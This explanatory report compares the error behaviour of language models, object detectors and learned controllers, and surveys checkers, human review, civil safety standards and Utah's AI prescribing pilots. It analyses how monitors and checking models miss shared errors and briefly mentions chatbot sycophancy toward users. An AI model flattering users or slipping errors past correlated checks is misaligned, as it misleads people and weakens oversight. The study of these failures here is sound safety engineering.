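Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If the scoring deducted nine points for each error instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about −29, assuming it answered the same questions. A student revising for a quiz might still prefer Fable 5.2, but a pharmacist might want the model that declines to answer.

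In earlier models too, high accuracy did not guarantee that a model would abstain when it lacked the answer. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on this test in June 2026 but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic found that when models could not look anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, which left its net score slightly lower.

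Older rates are of little use for judging current models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which makes the present version harder for most models. The rise to 67 therefore probably understates the improvement. The questions are deliberately difficult, and someone who asks a chatbot with web search about well-known subjects will see far fewer errors.

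### Misses and false alarms in a detector

Developers train an object detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. The training algorithm penalises missed objects, misplaced boxes and wrong labels. The detector can only use labels from a fixed list, so if the list includes "truck" and "tank" but not "crane", it will either fail to report a crane or mislabel it. In a 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings describes confident mislabelling as very common in computer vision and gives the example of a drone that identifies a truck as a tank.

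Engineers can choose which errors they get more of by moving the threshold. Suppose a detector searches a million image tiles of countryside for missile launchers, and 100 of the tiles contain one. With made-up but realistic rates, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
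| Medium | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

At the medium setting, the detector finds 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on only 1% of empty tiles. Most people would call that a good detector, yet more than 99 out of 100 alarms are false. Launchers are so rare that 1% of the empty tiles vastly outnumber 95% of the tiles with launchers. In general, if b is the share of tiles that contain a launcher (the base rate), h the share of launchers found and f the false-alarm rate on empty tiles, then

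share of alarms that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

If the same detector is used with the same threshold at a military depot where one tile in five shows a launcher, 96% of its alarms are real. Someone who had used it only at the depot would have good reason to trust its alarms there, but not over open country.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. If the detector's score is an accurate probability p, an alarm is worthwhile when

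p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1%. The same calculation determines when a language model should answer and when it should abstain. In practice, a detector's scores are often poor estimates of probability, so engineers have to set the threshold by testing.

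Cummings attributes about 10% of the self-driving crashes in US federal data to missed detections. False detections have caused roughly twice as many, though the exact number is unknown. In these crashes, the car brakes hard for something that isn't there and the vehicle behind hits it. The developers' detection thresholds aren't necessarily too low, because failing to detect one pedestrian can do more harm than many rear-end collisions. To reduce both kinds of error at once, developers need a better detector or more information, such as from a second sensor.

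### Small errors that grow in a controller

A controller's output affects its own next input. Suppose a car is one centimetre off its line and the controller issues 20 commands a second. If each command reduces the deviation by 10%, the car is a twentieth of a millimetre off after 50 commands, which take two and a half seconds. If each command increases the deviation by 10%, the car is 1.17 metres off after the same time, even though the individual commands in the two cases may look almost alike.

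In imitation learning, developers train the controller to copy the commands of an expert, such as a human driver. Experts rarely drift towards the kerb, so the training data contain few examples of steering away from it. Once a small mistake takes the car there, the controller is more likely to make another because the situation is unfamiliar. Distribution shift usually comes from a change in the world, but here the controller's own mistakes cause it.

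In a simple worst case, the controller has a probability ε of making its first mistake at any step, and it never recovers. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong commands is roughly εT²/2, compared with εT if it recovered at once from every mistake. If ε is one in 10,000 and the controller takes 1,200 steps a minute, that is about 70 wrong commands in the first minute instead of 0.12. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved in 2010 that errors in imitation learning can grow with the square of the time. One remedy is to let the controller drive under supervision during training and have the expert supply the right command for the situations it gets into.

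Reinforcement learning does something similar without the expert. The controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and a formula rewards good results. Because its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. But it learns only what the simulator contains and what the formula rewards. If the simulator's tyres grip better than real ones, the controller may correct too late on a wet road. If the formula rewards staying near the centre of the lane but leaves out comfort, the controller may swerve constantly from side to side.

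Language models have a version of this problem when they work as agents on long tasks, because each step builds on the text and files from earlier steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right and never corrects a mistake will complete about 37% of 100-step tasks without error. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. They can also stop and check their work, which a controller in a moving car has little time to do.

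### The three kinds of system compared

| | Language model | Object detector | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of outputs | Almost any text | Boxes, scores and labels from a fixed list | Numbers, usually within set limits |
| Can anyone check an error at once? | Often for code; seldom for obscure facts | Yes, if a person or another sensor covers the same scene | The machine's motion reveals it, sometimes too late |
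| Can the system abstain? | Yes, if its training encourages this | Only if designers add a way to report uncertainty | Usually not |
| Do errors cluster? | By topic and within a conversation | In similar conditions and successive images | Very strongly, because each error affects the next input |

Failures are easier to list in advance when a system has a narrow range of outputs, but they can still be severe. A small steering angle is an ordinary output, but if the controller holds it too long at motorway speed, the car will leave the road.

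The systems differ in their ability to abstain more than the table can show. A chatbot can output "I don't know", so the user learns that the answer is missing. A detector outputs nothing when its score falls below the threshold, and the planning software receives the same signal as it would from an empty road. A controller cannot abstain at all, since holding the steering still is also a command. The Gemini models' low hallucination rate depends on abstaining, which most controllers can't do, so it is little evidence of how a controller would behave when its inputs are unclear.

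A language model's errors can also cluster by user. Sycophancy, for example, mostly affects people who have already made up their minds. It has no obvious counterpart in a detector trained on labelled images, because the detector receives no information about what its user hopes to see.

### Do neural networks give different outputs for the same input?

Cummings also contrasts neural networks with rule-based AI, claiming that rule-based systems are deterministic but that with neural networks, "even with the same input, the outputs will be different". This is wrong about neural networks in general, although chatbots do often give different answers to the same question.

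A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it runs on the same input with the same arithmetic in the same order. A detector in a car can work this way, and so can a language model, which calculates the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text. The model's text varies because the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Developers do this to make the text less repetitive, but they can switch it off and always take the most probable token.

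Online chatbots may still vary after that, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Companies process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

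In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Some engineers accept the variation because preventing it slows the system down.

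Rule-based software can also give different outputs for the same input, for example if it uses random numbers or runs several processes at once that can finish in a different order. Cummings plots AI systems on a chart of risk with non-determinism as one axis. A system's position on that axis depends partly on its settings, so the same language model could move a long way along it without any change to its weights.

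Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure, find its cause and confirm that a repair worked. But a repeatable system may also repeat its errors. With sampling switched off, DeepSeek-V3 would probably have given Kalai the same wrong birthday three times, which might have looked more convincing. Variation between answers can serve as a warning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and the experiment with paired answers relied on the same idea. This warning can fail, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

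A repeatable system can still be unpredictable on untested inputs. A deterministic detector can find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in the next, because a moving camera almost never records the same pixels twice.

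## How checks, backups and human users change the effect of an error

A car whose object detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred will not hit one pedestrian in a hundred, because another sensor or the driver may prevent the collision. For a system with one protection,

P(system fails) = P(model errs) × P(protection misses the error, given that the model erred)

The second factor depends on the particular errors this model makes. The protection's miss rate on errors in general can replace it only if the model and the protection fail independently.

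A good service record is therefore evidence about the model and its protections together. A company can't rely on that record if it puts the same model into a product without those protections.

### What the usual protections catch

The simplest protection is a limit on permitted actions, which ordinary software enforces after the model produces its output. An infusion pump can reject any dose above a maximum, whatever the model recommends. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, point out that an instruction in a chatbot's prompt does not set such a limit, because nothing forces the model to follow it. They want generative models only to propose actions, with separate software deciding which ones to carry out. Limits stop extreme commands but let through wrong ones within the permitted range. They can also miss errors that accumulate over repeated actions. On the 737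 MAX, the software limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, but not how many times it could activate.

The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, backs up a complex controller with a simpler, verified one. The complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays within the range of states from which the simple controller could bring it to safety. When the machine reaches the boundary of that range, a switch transfers control to the simple controller. Engineers therefore have to verify the simple controller, the switch and the boundary, but not the complex controller. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a secondary controller based on the well-tried control laws of the 747.

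Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, and the simple controller can only brake. On a dry road it slows the car by 8 metres per second every second and needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the switch must act at least 25 metres from the lorry. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs 50 metres. If the engineers calculated the boundary for a dry road, the car will hit the lorry at about 14 metres per second, although every part worked as designed. If no sensor detects the lorry, the switch will not act.

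Redundant sensors deal with some of these cases. With three sensors, software can use the middle reading, so a single false reading, like the one MCAS received, has little effect. But one cause can affect all the copies. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration disrupted all three parts of a triply redundant system. Fog can similarly impair three cameras at once, which is a reason to add a radar instead of a fourth camera.

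A runtime monitor, or guard, checks what the system does while it is operating. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking that a planned path stays clear of known obstacles, for example, is easier than planning the path. A guard may not need detailed information about the system either. A few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow are enough to tell whether a reactor core is in a safe state.

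Some monitors compare two separately written programs. Knight and Leveson describe one on the Airbus A310, which disconnected the control system for the slats and flaps if its two programs disagreed for too long, and one on Swedish railways, which turned the signals red. Both responses were safe because the A310's crew had backup procedures and the trains could stop. A monitor is much less useful if the machine has no safe state to go to, or if the monitor relies on the same faulty information as the system it checks. It is hard to write a simple check for whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right, so developers often have a second language model or a person check it.

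### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose a model errs on one demand in 100, and a checker misses one error in 1,000. If they fail independently, one demand in 100,000 ends in failure.

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the checker fail, such as a frozen sensor that feeds both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a million demands, the model makes 10,000 errors. The checker misses all 1,000 that share the cause and about 9 of the other 9,000. The system therefore fails about 1,009 times, or once in roughly 1,000 demands, about 100 times the rate in the first calculation.

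If e is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that also defeat the checker, and m the checker's miss rate on the rest, the system's failure rate is e × [c + (1 − c)m]. Two checkers show which term matters:

| Share of errors that also defeat the checker | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in a million of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
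| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, a checker that is a thousand times better makes almost no difference. Giving the checker its own sensor would help more.

The measured miss rate also depends on how testers chose the errors. If they planted errors for the checker to find, they may have left out those that the checker and the model both make. Testing the checker on the model's own errors avoids this, but by the rule of three, the checker must catch 3,000 in a row to support a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the model makes one error per 100 demands, collecting 3,000 errors takes about 300,000 demands.

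Measuring how often two redundant programs fail together is feasible for many products but not for flight controls. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. Showing that two programs almost never fail together takes about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

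### Programs that people and AI agents wrote separately

Redundancy works well against wear because separate parts seldom wear out at the same moment. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a similar approach to design faults, called N-version programming. Several teams each write their own program for the same task, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Any gain in reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

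Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on the same million test cases. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

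Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, several students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees when they do, and more than one student forgot the second possibility.

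Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained why this can happen to people who never communicate. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hard 1%. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together on one input in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000 because the same inputs are hard for both. Using different development methods can help if it leads the programs to find different inputs hard.

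Students wrote these programs, and none was longer than about 1,000 lines, which critics might see as a weakness of the experiment. Knight and Leveson reply that the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. They conclude that N-version programming may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

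Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. One very bad program inflates the expected figure. Among the 17 Rust programs, 5 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred. Many programs from different companies' models made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

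Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain comes from outvoting the worst program, which accounts for more than half of all the individual failures. That program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting protected well against one very unreliable program but gave little protection against the shared mistake.

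### Language models that check each other

The same question arises when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate weaker models because they accepted mistakes that they would also have made.

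Using a checker from a different company therefore helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

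In one version of the test, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and in another version it was slightly higher. The formula helps explain why the difference was small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering the share that each model accepts from 20% to 17.5% would have about the same effect.

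Adding more models doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a test, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3%. Any scheme that selects one of the models' answers must therefore get at least 5.2% of the 330 problems wrong. The true rate is uncertain because only 17 problems defeated every model, and Chen gives a range of 3% to 8%. Newer models will solve some of these problems, but they may share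 their remaining mistakes with each other if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues.

These experiments tested language models checking language models. They don't show how often a radar or a hand-written rule, which shares no training data with the model, would also miss the model's errors. Such checkers are probably more independent, provided they don't receive their inputs from the model.

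### The human reviewer's failure rate

A person who approves or rejects a model's output can also miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The second form is a particular problem with detectors, because a missed object leaves nothing on the screen to review. No one can approve 20 steering commands a second, so a driver can only watch and intervene.

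In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the tempting answer about half the time. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Participants without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Their confidence was 12 points higher overall than that of participants without one.

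Professionals do better, though not nearly as well as the checker in the worked example. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. If a reviewer misses 35% of errors, a model error rate of one in 100 becomes a system failure rate of about one in 280. This estimate is optimistic because it counts only cases in which the physician already had the right answer.

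When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused this difference, since harder questions may produce both plausible citations and hesitant physicians. But a misleading source could be a common cause of both the model's error and a human checker's failure to catch it.

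Training does not fully protect users from wrong advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o available. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other. Part of that gap exists because correct advice helped the other group. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone.

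*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower figure from an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, with or without time pressure. The rate was higher among assessments with wrong advice, because the 560 also include those with correct advice. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments.

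Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. If a model made 100 errors in 10,000 answers, a reviewer with those rates would catch 20 of the errors but reject about 720 correct answers. People would probably behave differently with such a reliable model, so an organisation needs to measure its reviewers in its own setting. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior US military official suggested that the Pentagon, in its haste, may not have done such monitoring.

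### Is fluent text harder to check than an image or an alarm?

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more credible than that of older automated systems. The most direct test is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI's findings on chest X-rays. The findings came with a written explanation, a heat map marking the relevant part of the image, both, or neither. All the findings came from the same AI model, which was right 70% of the time.

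When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked the text far more and thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate. The differences cancelled out across all cases because text made participants agree with the AI more often, which helped when it was right.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations, such as marked images, did not prevent this. Kayser and colleagues did not test alarms, so their result should not be extended to them. An alarm contains no argument that could persuade users, but if 99 out of 100 alarms are false, users may learn to ignore them and miss real dangers because they trust the system too little.

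### When review works

Review can still do more good than harm. In the dermatology study, physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so the trial supports giving physicians AI more strongly than it supports relying on them to catch its errors.

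Incentives and feedback make people check more carefully. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 42% of faulty advice when they earned 20 cents for a right answer and learned immediately whether they were correct, compared with 20% without these conditions. Few hospitals or military headquarters can offer immediate feedback, because the right answer may take weeks to emerge or never become known.

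Another approach is to show reviewers which answers need closer checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the errors were planted, the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. They would be more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, so the light might be green even though the advice was wrong.

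## Civil safety standards and their rules for reusing a proven system

Aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medicine each have their own safety standards, but engineers in all four follow much the same steps, from defining a system's purpose to controlling changes after release. Several of these standards also contain rules for manufacturers who want credit for a system's past record. Committees wrote these rules for conventional software, but the same conditions can be applied to a chatbot's record.

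### From intended use to change control

A team building automatic emergency braking for a city car would start, like the makers of an autopilot, by describing the roads, speeds, weather and drivers the system must handle. It would also look for hazards, including those that safety measures create. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which removes one hazard but adds another because it can fail.

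Next, the team sets safety requirements, which are stricter for worse hazards. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that injury could happen, and how hard the harm would be to avoid. A hazard rated highest on all three gets level D, the strictest. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, to C, B, A and finally ordinary quality management.

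The team then designs the system, verifies it and writes the safety case. Here Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the useful claim drawn from it. For example, a test might show that the detector found everyone in 10,000 images. The safety case must claim that the car will detect people on the road, so the team also has to argue that the images resemble the road.

After release, the manufacturer monitors the system and controls changes to it. Updates are also a hazard. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this incident as a reason to include the distribution of updates in the risk analysis of AI services.

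### Why learned behaviour is hard to verify

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, illustrates how verification normally works. Engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. A low-level requirement for a car's brakes might be to ignore a wheel-speed sensor that differs from the others by more than 5% for a tenth of a second. A programmer can implement this in a few lines, and testers can try differences of 4.9% and 5.1%. A reviewer can trace every line of code back to a requirement. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that never runs during testing suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

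This doesn't work for the part of the system that detects pedestrians. The team can require it to detect everyone within 40 metres, but nobody can write low-level requirements for what a person looks like to a camera. That is why the team is using a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and a reviewer can't point to the ones that deal with wheelchairs or umbrellas.

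Structural coverage also becomes almost meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. They add that developers train a network on powerful computers but run it on much smaller ones in the aircraft, which can subtly change its behaviour.

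In effect, the training data partly replace the low-level requirements. If the people who labelled the images skipped everyone partly hidden behind a parked car, they have specified a detector that ignores such people, and no reviewer will find that decision in a requirements document. Hazard analysis also suffers, because analysts usually start from what a component should do and ask what would happen if it did something else.

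### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responds to this with what it calls learning assurance. Applicants still design and test the whole system as before, but they also follow a second process for the data and training. They have to show that the data are complete, correctly labelled and representative of the system's operating conditions. They also have to estimate how much worse the network might do on new inputs, and record how they produced each version of it.

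EASA does not yet consider this sufficient for the most critical functions. DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and at the other levels only networks that stop learning before they enter service. EASA noted in 2024 that its high safety standards were pushing some companies back towards an older method, AI based on explicit knowledge and rules.

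The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed with the company on what evidence would be acceptable. Collins chose a level D function, in which errors have only minor consequences and the pilot makes the decision. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power, so engineers presumably had correct answers to compare it with. A pedestrian detector has no such reference, so the Collins case is of limited use as a guide to harder applications.

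Aviation still has no finished standard for machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the two bodies expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on example uses and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

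EASA's rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on EASA's first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. A June 2026 draft of EASA's technical guidance extends to reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations and that a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

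### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. An emergency braking system can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned, for example because its camera can't detect a dark coat at night. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers make the known hazardous situations safer through better design, and they search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. They also have to argue that the risk from situations they haven't found is acceptably low, which is hard for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

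ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts these two standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for a trained model, the quality of the model's data, the safety argument and monitoring in service. As a "publicly available specification", it is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and contains long lists of topics the case should address, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would reveal a wrong assumption in the safety case, and track them once the vehicles are on the road. This approach suits learned components because it doesn't depend on low-level requirements, but it makes the result depend heavily on how sceptical the assessor is.

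### Nuclear power and industrial plant

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has commissioned reviews of AI since 2020 and tried out AI safety cases in a "sandbox" in 2023, but its approach is still developing. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, says that missing specifications and opaque decisions make hazard analysis very difficult. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI, including the operators, monitors and backups, before analysing the AI itself. Bloomfield co-founded Adelard, so the report's agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not independent support for their view.

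Adelard largely rules out systems that keep learning in service. A safety case for one would have to show that every change the system might make to itself is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Many of the proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where people have time to check the output. But Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant that installs no AI systems could still come to depend on AI-written code.

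IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has no obvious place for neural networks either. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that no one Ladkin knew who was working on the next edition could see how a deep neural network could meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them were writing a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to enclose such a network in a critical system. Ladkin also thought that code from language models could not comply, since the standard has more than 50 documentation requirements. Models have become much better at programming since July 2025, but that doesn't answer the objection, which concerned evidence of how the code was written.

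### Medical devices

US medical regulation has gone furthest in dealing with changes. Manufacturers normally need a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which developers may want to retrain every few months. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

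A plan describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the new version misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed set of images. The maker can't use the plan to make the program detect lung cancer, because the program has to keep its intended use.

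Such a plan works best when someone can define a good output in advance. This is harder for generative AI because its outputs are open-ended. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024. A year later it discussed those for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised at the time.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. Physicians then review decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

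Other accounts differ on details. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions, and in the final stage physicians review a 10% sample each month. They also review every case involving a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

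The limits on what the system can do matter as much as the reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system serves only adults, doesn't treat severe acne and prescribes only drugs applied to the skin. It uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. A reviewer can list every prescription it could issue, which nobody could do for a chatbot's answers.

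If the system's true rate of agreement with physicians is 96%, about what the company claims from earlier cases, it has a 79% chance of agreeing with them on at least 95 of 100 patients. A system with a true rate of 92% would still have an 18% chance. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious adverse event support a rate below 3%, and 500 support a rate below 0.6%. Such evidence would be weak for a heart drug but may be adequate for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm.

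The agreement rate may also overstate the system's accuracy. If the physicians see its recommendation before forming their own, automation bias will make some of them agree with mistakes. In the last stage, a mistake made once in 1,000 prescriptions will appear in a 10% sample only about once in every 10,000 prescriptions. The review of all side effects should catch harmful mistakes sooner, but not a misdiagnosis that leads to an ineffective cream.

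An earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, divides its evidence more finely, by class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. Good decisions about blood-pressure tablets therefore don't count towards the 250 needed for diabetes drugs.

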